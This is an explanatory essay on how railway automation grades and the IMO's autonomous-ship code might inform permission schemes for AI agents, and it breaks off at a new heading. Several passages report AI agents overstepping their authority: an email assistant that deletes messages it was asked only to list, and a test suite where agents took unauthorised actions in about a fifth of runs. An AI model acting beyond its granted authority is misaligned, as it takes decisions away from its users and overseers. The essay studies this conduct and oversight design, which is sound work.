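# What rail and shipping automation grades suggest for classifying AI agent autonomy

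## What an automation grade records and what an AI agent's permissions control

An automation grade is a label, usually a number, for how people and a technical system divide the work of running a vehicle or machine. Railways grade trains this way, carmakers grade driving systems, and ship regulators spent several years trying to grade ships. Researchers have more recently proposed similar grades for AI agents because, like transport regulators, companies that use agents must decide how much the system may do before a person has to approve it.

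An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal someone gave it. However, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition, and even the leading developers stress different things. OpenAI's definition is about a system doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's is about a language model choosing its own steps and tools. This disagreement matters less for questions of permission, because both definitions cover systems that act as well as answer. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket instead of just listing flights as a chatbot would.

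Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, describes agents that book flights, move money and handle customer service, and businesses that are still too wary to let them make important decisions. Most of those businesses have a person review critical decisions first, so the agents have to wait. On 1 December 2026 Amazon's cloud-computing arm released a preview of Greenlight, a service meant to remove the wait. A company writes rules for its agents, and the service verifies that the agents will follow them using automated reasoning, a branch of computer science that proves or disproves statements by mathematical logic. Someone still has to choose the rules. If a company lets an agent refund up to $5,000 without approval, a proof can guarantee that the agent stays within that limit, but it can't show whether a $500 limit would have been wiser.

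*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action their agents take. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least a fifth of them let agents act without sign-off but cannot audit everything they do.

A permission determines whether an agent may take an action alone, only with a person's approval, or not at all. Permissions can be based on an action's consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant supervised one agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, from a morning inbox to the end of an airport trip. The researchers sorted the actions by whether they spent money, sent or published information, deleted something or opened private information. Five actions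 did none of these and ran automatically. The day's goals required 11 of the 18 actions. The other 7 went further than anyone had asked, such as calling the airport or reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. Spending, sending and deleting each included both required and overreaching actions, so a rule allowing everything in one of those categories would have permitted an overreach, and a rule barring everything would have blocked a required action.

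### Capability, autonomy, authority and risk

A system's capability is what it can do, its autonomy is what it does without a person, and its authority is what someone has allowed it to do. Permissions put that authority in writing. Risk is what happens if the system fails.

People often blur this distinction when they call systems "autonomous". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, explains that robotics and AI researchers long used the word for systems with both the ability and the authority to make their own decisions. People later used it more loosely to mean "automated". The document avoids the word.

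An email example shows how capability, autonomy, authority and risk differ. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she might archive or delete. The agent returns its list, but it has also archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. It had the capability to delete and did so autonomously, without checking with her, but it had authority only to suggest. As for risk, the deletions did no harm because the messages were promotions. Emily can still object, but only because the agent exceeded its authority.

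To measure how often agents do this, Zhang and colleagues built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task left the forbidden action technically possible, so only the agent's own restraint could prevent it. Agents took an action outside their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. The tasks reproduce the pressures under which real agents had gone wrong, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use. The rate was nearly the same when the models were set to low reasoning effort (19.3%) as to high (19.1%), so extra reasoning is no substitute for a check on authority. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped about as often when the action did direct harm (17.9%) as when it did none (20.8%), so an evaluator who counts only harmful outcomes will miss much of the overstepping. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less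 often (14.0% of runs against 21.6%), but they chose when to ask, so asking may not be the cause.

Part of the difficulty is that authority over an agent is hard to state exactly. Conventional software has access rules that clearly separate permitted actions from forbidden ones, but people instruct agents mostly in ordinary language, which leaves gaps for the agent to fill. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and adds that users of agents also give up much of their control over how the agent does it. Emily's request specified the task and left the method open, or at least the agent behaved as if it did.

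An agent's autonomy also doesn't determine its risk. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction, from efficacy, an agent's power to change its surroundings. The paper contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Both might run for hours without guidance, but only the second can lose the money directly. The same model could power either, because they differ in their tools and setting. A model's grade would therefore give little information about risk, and permissions have to be set for the model as a company has deployed it.

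Some classification schemes assess these properties separately but combine them into a single result. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent's autonomy, its authority to act, the reach of any harm and the reversibility of its actions as separate items among twelve. A high score on any one of them puts the agent in the top risk tier. This design is cautious, but it puts an agent that works unsupervised on fully reversible tasks in the same tier as a supervised agent that can do irreversible damage. A company would know from the tier that it should be careful, but not which action should require approval.

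### Where numbered scales came from

Numbered scales of automation go back to work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer deciding and acting alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked which functions designers should automate and to what extent. They used separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a system could be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another. For driving, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a single scale in 2013. A committee of American-based engineers largely adopted it, added a sixth level for full automation and issued the result as SAE International's *Taxonomy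 and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014).

In the current version of that ladder, the driver does everything at Level 0. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under stated conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does not need a person on standby because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, and a Level 5 system does the same without limits on where and when it drives. Several researchers, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, have since adapted the ladder to AI agents.

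### What a grade is for

Most confusion about grades comes from using one number for several purposes. The driving levels have been used to describe a system, to set the duties that go with it, and to decide whether anyone may use it.

Automation grades are intended only as descriptions. SAE International states that its taxonomy imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of performance, so a feature is not unsafe merely because it falls short of the Level 4 definition. A higher level also does not mean a better or more advanced product. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, because no set of tests could conclusively verify the level.

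California uses the levels to set duties. The state's rules define an autonomous vehicle as one at Level 3 or above, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Tesla's system counts as Level 2, so the person behind the wheel is legally the driver, and the company doesn't have to file the reports the state requires for autonomous vehicles. This arrangement is easy to administer, but because the level depends on the manufacturer's own design intent, a company that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to describe its product as lower-level.

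In their 2022 report on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission borrowed much of the engineers' vocabulary but recommended a test for permission that does not depend on automation levels. A public authority would have to be satisfied that a feature can drive safely and legally even if nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The manufacturer would submit a safety case to show this. Authorisation would also determine the duties of the person in the driving seat, who would be immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it drives itself, but would still have to insure it and report accidents.

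Regulators have reason to be wary of using automation levels alone to decide which vehicles need approval. Driverless airport shuttles have run on enclosed tracks for decades, and SAE International classes them as Level 4. A car that drives itself on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, with a person ready to take over, is only Level 3, although it poses a much harder technical problem. If a regulator allowed everything up to Level 3 and required special approval for Level 4, the shuttle would need approval but the car would not. Both levels correctly record who must deal with a failure, but they leave out where the vehicle runs. SAE acknowledges that, for simplicity, it combined two independent things in one scale, the system's role and the conditions it works in. It asks anyone describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 to state the conditions as well.

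A permission rule would also need to account for what a person actually does, but the levels record only the role the person is supposed to play. In the taxonomy, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still responsible for taking over, and a Level 4 test car is still Level 4 whether or not a safety driver is watching it. This makes sense for describing a design, but a similar scale for AI agents would give the same grade to an agent whose user reads each approval request and to one whose user clicks "yes" without looking.

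### Why rail and shipping

Most of the terms borrowed to describe AI agents' autonomy come from cars, but comparing railways with ships is more useful because the two industries took opposite approaches to summarizing automation in a single number. The rail scale, the Grade of Automation (GoA), runs from 0, where a driver proceeds on sight, to 4, where the train needs no staff on board. For each grade, a fixed list of functions, such as keeping trains apart or closing the doors, shows whether staff or the system performs each one, so anyone unsure what a grade means can check the list.

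Ship regulators first used a scale closer to the driving levels. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for international shipping, began using four degrees of autonomy to review its existing rules, and it finished the review in 2021. Its non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships, adopted in 2026, omits the degrees and instead describes, for each function, who acts, who supervises, where those people are and within what limits the ship may operate.

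AI agents are more like ships than trains in that their functions vary. A train performs much the same functions every day, whereas an agent that sorts email in the morning may edit software or pay an invoice in the afternoon. A company could list the functions of a particular deployment, but no standard list exists for agents in general, and a grade without a list behind it could have the same problem as the shuttle. Even if the numbers aren't useful, the criteria behind the grades may be: who performs a function, whether someone can step in, what the limits are, and what the system does when it reaches them. Which of these criteria could be used to decide what an AI agent may do without a person's approval?

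## How rail grades divide the work between staff and system

The usual definition of a rail Grade of Automation (GoA) comes from *Railway applications* (2009), the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) safety standard for automated city railways. It defines a grade as the level of automation that results from how staff and a technical system share responsibility for a given set of basic functions. *Grade of Automation* (2023), a glossary entry from the European Union's rail agency (ERA), applies almost the same definition to main lines. A railway therefore has to decide whether staff or the system performs each function before it can know its grade.

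### Twelve functions, five grades

The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator on passenger trains that run without staff on board, reprints the standard's table of twelve functions in six groups. The version below uses plainer words and corrects one cell, on accelerating and braking at GoA2, where the regulator's copy has "staff".

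| Group | Function | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe movement | Set a safe route | Staff (system controls points) | System | System | System | System |
| | Keep trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| | Keep to a safe speed | Staff | Staff, with partial supervision by system | System | System | System |
| Driving | Accelerate and brake | Staff | Staff | System (corrected) | System | System |
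| Watching the track | Avoid hitting obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| | Avoid hitting people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Boarding | Operate the doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
| | Prevent injuries between cars or at the platform edge | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
| | Make sure it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
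| Running the train | Put it into service or take it out | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| | Monitor its condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Emergencies | Detect and handle faults, fire, derailment and evacuation | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

At GoA0, on-sight operation, the driver is responsible for everything and goes slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle. The one partial exception is that a system may control the points, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another.

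At GoA1, the system sets a safe route and keeps trains apart. The driver accelerates, brakes and watches the track, obeying signals beside the line or in the cab, while the system monitors the driver. The official name, "non-automated train operation", is a little misleading because the system performs two functions and helps with a third.

In GoA2, or semi-automated operation, the system also takes over keeping to a safe speed, accelerating and braking. The driver stays in the front cab to watch the track and stop the train if something is in the way. This monitoring is demanding when the driver has little else to do. Staff are also still responsible for leaving each station safely.

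At GoA3 (driverless operation), nobody has to sit at the front, so the system must also prevent collisions with obstacles and people. A member of staff still travels on the train and deals with emergencies. Either that person or the system may handle the doors and the departure.

At GoA4, unattended operation, trains run with no staff on board. The system takes over the boarding functions, puts trains into service and takes them out, and monitors their condition. Handling emergencies is the only function people may still perform, and they do it from a control centre.

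The system must perform none of the twelve functions at GoA0, two at GoA1, four at GoA2, six at GoA3 and eleven at GoA4, where it may share the twelfth. The increases are uneven and the functions don't all matter equally, so the grade numbers give only the order of the grades. For example, GoA4 isn't twice as automated as GoA2 in any useful sense.

### Who drives at GoA2

The original table in the 2009 IEC standard assigns accelerating and braking at GoA2 to the system, whereas the regulator's copy assigns them to the driver. The standard's definition of semi-automated operation agrees with the original table, and IEC's *Railway applications* (2014), a companion standard on train control, has the same entry. The companion's current edition, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), counts GoA2 as automatic driving, along with GoA3 and GoA4. If the regulator's copy were right, drivers would still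 drive the train at GoA2, and the only difference from GoA1 would be that the system ensured a safe speed.

The main-line documents also assign driving to the system at GoA2. EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), a specification from a group of European railways, requires equipment on the train to command the motors and brakes at GoA2 and above. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, describes GoA2 as automatic driving with a driver in the cab. The Office of Rail and Road describes the British edition of the standard as a replica of the international one, so the cell in the Office's table is almost certainly a copying error.

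The error doesn't affect the regulator's advice on GoA4, where the system drives in both versions. However, the regulator also offers its guidance as a reference point for GoA2 and GoA3 systems, and someone planning a GoA2 line could believe the cell. The error is easy to catch because the scale lists the functions behind each grade. If it had only names such as "semi-automated", readers would have nothing to check a mistaken description against.

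### What the number leaves open

Even if every cell in the table is correct, a grade does not specify several things about a railway. "Staff" in the table means that staff are responsible for a function, but a note to the table allows a technical system to carry it out. According to the 2014 IEC standard, a grade therefore sets which functions the system must perform, and the system may perform others too. For example, a train that opens and closes its own doors can still be GoA2.

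A rail grade therefore sets a minimum for what the system does, whereas an AI agent's permissions have to set a maximum. Suppose a company copied the rail definition and gave a certain grade to agents that draft and file documents by themselves. An agent with that grade would do at least this much, but the grade wouldn't prohibit it from also sending the documents to customers. The company would need a separate rule, a permission, to set that limit.

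There is a similar but smaller gap at GoA3, where the grade doesn't determine whether staff or the system operates the doors. The 2009 standard allows either to be responsible for the three boarding functions. The 2014 standard lists these functions under staff, but its rule about extra functions lets the system operate the doors. An attendant might therefore close the doors and check that nobody is caught in them on one GoA3 railway, while on another the system does both and the attendant waits for emergencies. After an injury at the doors, an investigator who knew only the grade wouldn't know whether to start with the attendant or the equipment.

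The 2009 standard defines an unattended (GoA4) train as one with no operations staff on board, where the technical system is responsible for all functions. But its table allows control-centre staff to handle emergencies, with the system or instead of it. "Unattended" therefore has to mean that no staff are on the train, because people may well be supervising it from elsewhere.

The Office of Rail and Road leaves many decisions to controllers. When a GoA4 train detects a safety-critical fault, it should report the fault to controllers, who choose whether to stop the train immediately or withdraw it at the next opportunity. If a passenger sets off an alarm between stations, controllers direct the train to a suitable stopping place. They can also have trains run through a station without stopping if there is an emergency there.

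Some of the regulator's rules for GoA4 resemble an AI agent's permissions much more closely than the grade does. A train that detects an obstacle must be able to brake by itself. Before it moves again, an authorised person should record the suspected cause, how someone resolved it and that it is safe to continue. The same kind of record is needed after the doors have failed to close a set number of times. But while something is still blocking the doors, the train must not move, even if a person orders it to. A single GoA4 train therefore has actions it may take alone, actions that need approval and actions that are off limits to everyone, so the grade can't be what separates them.

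The approval rules also let the train stop on its own, because stopping is usually safer, but they require a person to approve a restart after an unexplained stop. A company could use the same pattern for an agent that pays invoices. The agent could halt a batch of payments whenever the figures didn't match, but someone would have to record what went wrong before it resumed.

A grade describes a train in a particular operation, much as an agent's permissions apply to a particular deployment. The same train, with the same equipment, might run at GoA3 on one stretch of line and GoA2 on the next. The EUG specification requires that railways be able to bar a grade on part of a line or for a particular train. It also provides for changes of grade while the train is moving. When the grade drops, the person taking over the extra work has to acknowledge the change.

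### Docklands and Glasgow

London's Docklands Light Railway shows that a grade can differ from a system's capability. The railway opened in 1987, 22 years before the 2009 standard, and its designers planned from the start for it to run without drivers and to be able to run unattended. The Office of Rail and Road places it nominally at GoA3 but considers it technically capable of GoA4 if required. The grade reflects the work the railway gives its staff, including some that the equipment could do.

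The "3" doesn't mean that Docklands trains can't run without staff. Misreading an AI agent's grade in the same way could be more serious. An agent that must ask before deleting anything may still be able to delete without asking, as Emily's email assistant did. A low grade or a strict permission is therefore no evidence of what the agent would do if the restriction failed.

The Glasgow Subway, a circular underground line with 15 stations, began in 1896 as a manual railway, which the regulator would now class as GoA1. Its operator, Strathclyde Partnership for Transport (SPT), is spending £288 million on a modernisation intended to lead to unattended running. According to SPT's *Subway Modernisation*, the first of 17 new trains carried passengers in December 2023, and the new fleet has run the whole service since the end of June 2024. Unattended running cannot begin until the new signalling,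 platform doors and testing are complete.

That has taken longer than expected. Time Out's *The major UK city that will get driverless subway trains in 2026* (2025) predicted the change within a year. By the following summer, STV News' *Subway to shut for four Sundays over summer for driverless train trials* gave SPT's target as 2027. SPT's *Subway Sunday closures* (2026) lists four Sunday closures in July and August for final tests of the signalling and the move to a new control room. Scottish News' *Major changes passengers will notice on Glasgow Subway from this week* reported that the line reopened on 31 August 2026 with platform doors at only three stations. Unattended running had not yet begun.

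Glasgow has had its new trains in full service for more than two years without reaching GoA4. Much of what it still needs is in the stations and signalling rather than the trains. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a reliable record of its actions, a way to undo them and someone to call when it stops, none of which a better model would supply.

Glasgow's grade may still be unclear after the change. SPT officials quoted by Time Out expect that "there may be a requirement for some staff presence within the system". Staff on the platforms wouldn't affect the grade, but staff on the trains might, depending on which definition applies. The 2014 IEC standard counts people who serve passengers directly as operations staff, so an attendant who only answered questions would seem to keep a train out of GoA4. The EUG specification defines GoA4 as having nobody on board who is competent to operate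 the train, so the same attendant could be on board without changing the grade.

### Why the grades form a ladder

If either staff or the system can perform each of twelve functions, there are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to divide the work. The rail scale defines five of them, with some variation allowed at GoA3 and GoA4. Such a short scale is useful only if most of the other combinations are rare.

The five patterns are also nested. Whatever the system must do at one grade, it must also do at every higher grade, so the numbers form an order. Knowing that a line runs at GoA3 is enough to infer that the system keeps trains apart, drives them and watches the track. The number would be much less useful if some GoA3 lines automated the driving but left staff to keep trains apart.

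The grades nest for practical reasons. In the EUG specification, the equipment that drives the train is not safety-critical. A separate protection system enforces speed limits and keeps the train within the stretch of track it may use, and automatic driving is possible only where that system works. The driver can leave the front cab only when something else watches the track. For grades above GoA2, Europe's Rail added one component to replace the driver's perception and another to respond to incidents as a driver would. The last member of staff can leave the train only when someone or something else handles the doors, the train's condition and emergencies.

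From GoA2 upward, the scale therefore also shows whether staff are needed in the front cab, elsewhere on the train, or not on board at all. This probably helps explain why the scale is popular with railways, since they have to decide where to put staff anyway.

Train departures show what can change between grades. Under the EUG specification, an automatic train may leave only if its doors are confirmed closed and locked, it has valid instructions for the journey, no safety system is holding the brakes on, and several other conditions are met. These conditions are the same at GoA2, GoA3 and GoA4, but the grades differ in how the train is started once the conditions are met. At GoA2, the driver gives the command. At GoA3, the command may come from the attendant or from equipment beside the track, and at GoA4 the train starts automatically. The railways had formally agreed only the requirements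 for GoA1 and GoA2 and included the higher grades for information. Staged permissions for an AI agent could follow the same design, keeping the automatic checks after the company stops asking anyone to approve the action.

The grades are ordered by how much of the work the system does, and a railway doesn't have to pass through them in sequence. Docklands, for example, started out driverless. A train equipped for a higher grade can't necessarily operate at a lower one. The EUG specification allows a train to have equipment for GoA4 and none for the lower grades, and such a train could run automatically only on a line equipped for GoA4. A GoA2 train needs controls and displays for a driver, which a GoA4 train may not have.

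The scale also depends on knowing the functions in advance. Railways had more than a century of experience with drivers, guards and signallers, and the 2009 IEC standard based its list of hazards on what drivers and other staff used to do. The result is still incomplete. The Office of Rail and Road points out that a driver also notices damaged track and severe weather, and that staff respond to how passengers behave. None of these has its own row in the table. Under the standard, the list is a minimum and every new system requires a fresh analysis. Such an analysis is manageable on a closed track because a train there can do only a limited number of things.

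### Whether an agent's work forms a ladder

An AI agent's functions are harder to list. A company could list what an agent does in one job, such as reading customer emails, looking up orders and issuing refunds. But an agent with a web browser can do much of what a person can do online, and it may choose steps its user never thought of. In the airport-trip experiment described earlier, a list based on the user's request would have left out the agent's call to the airport.

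A list can also miss what people do without being told. A clerk who pays invoices may notice that a regular supplier has changed its bank details, just as a train driver may notice a damaged rail. A list entry that says "pay invoices" wouldn't cover this. A company that hands the function to an agent has to find out what else the clerk was doing and decide who will do it.

Companies also don't hand functions to agents in a common order. A shop might let its agent refund customers but not change the website, while a software firm might let its agent change the website but never spend money. Neither agent is more automated than the other in the way a GoA3 train is more automated than a GoA2 train. Automatic driving depends on train protection, but these functions don't depend on each other, so there is no technical reason to automate one first. Functions might be ordered by risk, but that order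 would vary with the business, because publishing a mistake could be trivial for the shop and disastrous for a bank.

The stakes of a single agent function can also vary. Deleting an email may remove an old advertisement or the only copy of a contract, whereas closing train doors is much the same task at every station. A rail table can therefore assign a whole function to the system, but a table for agents may need to divide a function by the amount of money involved, the recipient, or whether anyone can undo the action.

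A single grade for an agent would therefore usually either hide important differences or force the company to permit functions together that it wanted to keep separate. If grade 3 covered both refunds and website changes, the shop would have to let the agent change its website to get automatic refunds. If grade 3 meant one or the other, the number wouldn't show which the agent was allowed to do.

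The table behind the rail grades is more useful than the grades. With a similar table, a company can list the functions of one deployment and decide separately how much freedom the agent has in each. This is less convenient than a single grade because the company can't always rank two agents. One has clearly broader permissions than the other only if it has at least as much freedom in every function and more in some.

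Short ladders of grades may still work within a single function. In software development, an agent might suggest a change, then write it in a separate copy of the code, then add it to the main version, then release it to users. Each step builds on the previous one, so permission to go "as far as the main version" has a clear meaning. A company could let the agent go one step further without changing what it may do with customer data or money.

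Railways can look for missing functions before a line opens, but a company can't foresee everything a general-purpose agent might try. It therefore needs a default for actions that no row covers, and the cautious default is to require approval. The more varied the agent's work, the more often this will interrupt someone, and the more tempted they'll be to click "yes" without reading.

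## How ship regulators moved from four degrees of autonomy to modes of operation

Governments wrote the international rules of shipping for ships with a crew on board. In 2018 the IMO began a regulatory scoping exercise to find which of those rules would cause problems for ships that relied less on their crew or had none. Its announcement (IMO, 2018) gave preliminary definitions of a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship (MASS) and of four degrees of autonomy. The degrees were a tool for sorting rules, not for deciding whether to approve or ban a ship.

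### How the scoping exercise worked

The exercise had two steps. In the first, governments that had volunteered for the work went through the treaties provision by provision and gave each one a letter:

- A: the provision applies to autonomous ships and prevents them from operating.
- B: it applies, doesn't prevent them from operating and needs no action.
- C: it applies and doesn't prevent them from operating, but it may need amending or clarifying, or may contain a gap.
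- D: it doesn't apply to autonomous ships.

The reviewers chose a letter for each degree of autonomy separately, because the answer could differ between degrees. For example, a rule that an officer must stand watch on the bridge causes no difficulty (B) when a ship has crew on board, but it rules out (A) a ship with nobody on board.

In the second step, the reviewers recommended how to address the problems they had found. They could reinterpret a rule or accept an equivalent arrangement, amend the rule, propose a new treaty or code, or choose none of these. For SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, their recommendations included all four options.

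That range worried the classification societies, the organisations that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. Their international association, IACS, argued in *Comments on documents MSC 102/5/1...* (2021), a submission to the IMO, that amending SOLAS chapter by chapter would be slow and hard to coordinate. IACS also said this could confuse the operators of conventional ships, which would make up most of the world's fleet for a long time. It recommended one new SOLAS chapter supported by a separate code. The IMO has since taken much the same route, starting with the code.

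### Four degrees and two questions

The degrees are easier to compare if the person or system in control is separated from the people on board.

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Who is on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, with some automated operations that may at times run unsupervised | Seafarers ready to take control |
| Two | People at another location | Seafarers available to take control |
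| Three | People at another location | No seafarers |
| Four | The ship's operating system, which makes decisions and determines actions by itself | Not stated |

The scale therefore combines how much the ship decides with where the people are. Between degrees one and two, control moves off the ship, but the ship doesn't have to make any more decisions itself. Between degrees two and three, the remaining seafarers leave. The ship takes over the decisions only at degree four, whose definition doesn't mention people.

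A higher degree doesn't always mean more automation. Someone on shore could steer a degree three ship by hand over a video link, while software on a degree one ship chooses the course across an empty ocean with the crew close by.

The IMO anticipated part of this problem. It stated that the degrees weren't a hierarchy and that a ship could operate at more than one of them during a single voyage. Both caveats were correct, but they removed most of what people expect from a numbered scale. Someone told that a ship was "degree three" couldn't tell whether it was more automated than a degree two ship, or whether it would still be degree three later in the voyage.

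Whether a train has staff aboard mostly depends on how automated it is, because staff can leave only when equipment takes over their work. A ship's crew can do the same job from elsewhere over a radio link, so an empty bridge is weak evidence of automation.

The definition of degree four left out the role of people, which caused trouble during the review. According to the circular in which the IMO published the results in 2021, some reviewers assumed that a degree four ship had no crew on board, while others assumed that people supervised it remotely. Both could be true of the same ship, but reviewers could judge a rule differently depending on which they had in mind. For example, a rule might require the master, the person with overall legal responsibility for the ship, to decide whether it is safe to sail. The rule might need only clarification if the reviewer assumes that a master is watching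 from shore, but it could prevent the voyage if the reviewer assumes that no people are involved. Two governments could therefore give the same rule different letters even if they agreed on what it meant.

The circular also records calls to re-evaluate the degrees. IACS supported these calls because it had noticed that governments had developed their own assumptions and interpretations to complete the work. It suggested focusing on the functions or tasks that a ship carries out autonomously, and writing requirements for each function in which a system replaces a person or a remote operator replaces someone on board.

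However, IACS also noted that the reviewers found many of the same themes and gaps despite their different assumptions. Four rough categories were apparently good enough for a first survey of the rules, but they were much less suitable for writing technical requirements, because an engineer needs to know which job the system is doing.

### The MASS Code's scope and timetable

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) contains the full text. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments can decide whether to apply it. It covers cargo ships under the first chapter of SOLAS and any remote operations centres that help run them. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. The committee also invited governments to apply the code, as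 far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume.

In the next stage, an "experience-building phase", the IMO will collect evidence from people using the code. The committee's working group ran out of time to design this phase in May, so the committee asked for proposals for its December 2026 session. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the plan is then to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

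These dates may slip. According to the IMO report, several delegations told the committee that the timetable was unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption. The IMO has already missed earlier dates. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, a briefing by the law firm Haynes Boone, reported plans for a voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and a mandatory one on 1 January 2028. The voluntary code came almost two years late, and the mandatory one is now due four years later than planned.

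### What happened to the degrees

The code omits the degrees, but when the scoping exercise ended in 2021, the IMO committee still had in mind a code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". Some time before spring 2023, according to Haynes Boone, the committee asked the group drafting the code to consider amending the degrees if time allowed.

The IMO report's paragraphs on finishing and adopting the code don't explain why the degrees are missing. The code does much of what IACS had asked for in 2021, and one of its stated principles is to address matters "at the functional level". The IMO may well have accepted the argument about functions, but a submission from one organisation five years earlier doesn't establish the committee's reasons.

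The code keeps one trace of the old approach in its definition of a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". It gives no way to measure the degree, but this hardly matters in practice because another provision makes "MASS" mean any ship to which the code applies.

### What a mode of operation describes

The code uses modes of operation instead of degrees. A mode is the set of conditions under which a ship's functions run, that is, whether they run autonomously or by remote operation, and whether people are on board. The degrees combined these two questions, but the code treats them separately and for each function.

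Paragraph 8.6.2 of the code lists five things that the description of a mode should identify:

1. which functions are autonomous or remotely operated;
2. which person or software performs each of them;
3. how someone or something supervises those functions, and who or what that is;
4. where the performers and supervisors are, on board or elsewhere;
5. which other systems and staff take part.

The code uses "agent" to mean any person or software that performs or supervises a function, a much broader meaning than that of "AI agent". One piece of software may therefore supervise another, although the code separately requires a human master for every ship.

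The record that accompanies a ship's safety certificate has a blank table for this information. The example below fills in part of it for an imaginary cargo ship with a small crew.

| Voyage phase | Function | Mode | Who performs it, and where | Who supervises it, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Avoiding collisions | 1 (autonomous) | Software on the ship | Remote operator on shore |
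| Open sea | Avoiding collisions | 2 (remote) | Remote operator on shore | Master on board |
| Open sea | Detecting fire | 1 (autonomous) | Software on the ship | Crew on board |
| Approaching port | Avoiding collisions | 2 (remote) | Remote operator on shore | Master on board |

No single degree fits this ship. When it avoids collisions by remote operation, it looks like degree two, but its fire detection is autonomous at the same time. When software avoids collisions, the ship could be degree one because it has a crew on board, or degree four because the software makes the decisions. The table avoids this problem. The numbers in its third column are only labels that keep one ship's paperwork consistent, so mode 2 on this ship is unrelated to mode 2 on another.

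The code divides navigation into planning the voyage, maintaining awareness of the situation, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Any of these can be autonomous or remote while the others aren't, and only the relevant requirements then apply. A company could divide an AI agent's work the same way. "Customer service" is too broad to be a useful category, because it includes both answering a question about opening hours and closing someone's account.

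**Who performs the function.** The code defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying out an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used almost the same four stages in 2000, and IACS had proposed a similar list as the starting point for defining autonomy. To avoid a collision, for example, software might detect another ship and calculate its path, a remote operator might decide to turn, and the autopilot might make the turn.

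Under the code, a process is autonomous if its makers designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. Because gathering information counts as a control action, software that chose by itself where to point a camera could qualify even if a person made every steering decision. An entry that reads "avoiding collisions: autonomous" is therefore informative only if it also shows which of the four stages the software performs.

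The four stages suit AI agents well, but a company would need to set permissions for the first stage, gathering information, as well as the last, acting. An agent can do harm just by looking something up, for example if it opens private medical records to answer a routine question. Requiring approval only when the agent acts would not prevent this.

The four degrees left it unclear who supervises, so reviewers interpreted degree four very differently. The code's table has a separate column for supervision, so a blank cell is obvious. The same column would work for AI agents with almost no change. "The agent issues refunds" and "the agent issues refunds, and the duty manager reviews them each evening" describe the same autonomy but different risks.

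On a ship, people's location affects what they can see and whether a lost connection can cut them off. This criterion needs changing for AI agents, since nearly everyone who supervises one does so through a screen. A reviewer's physical location matters far less than whether the approval request appears in the program they are already using, with the relevant documents attached, or in an inbox where it may go unread for days.

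The blank table has no column for other systems and staff, so the ship's owner has to describe them in the concept of operations, a document setting out what the ship is and how it will run. They would be easy to overlook when classifying AI agents too. For example, an agent that refunds customers relies on a database of orders. If an employee enters the wrong card number, the agent can pay the wrong person while staying within its permissions.

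A ship can change modes between phases of a voyage, and the concept of operations should give the procedure and criteria for each change. The scoping exercise had noted only that a ship's degree of autonomy might change. With written criteria, a crew can know in advance when to expect a change, such as a remote operator taking over once traffic reaches a certain density.

### Approval within a mode

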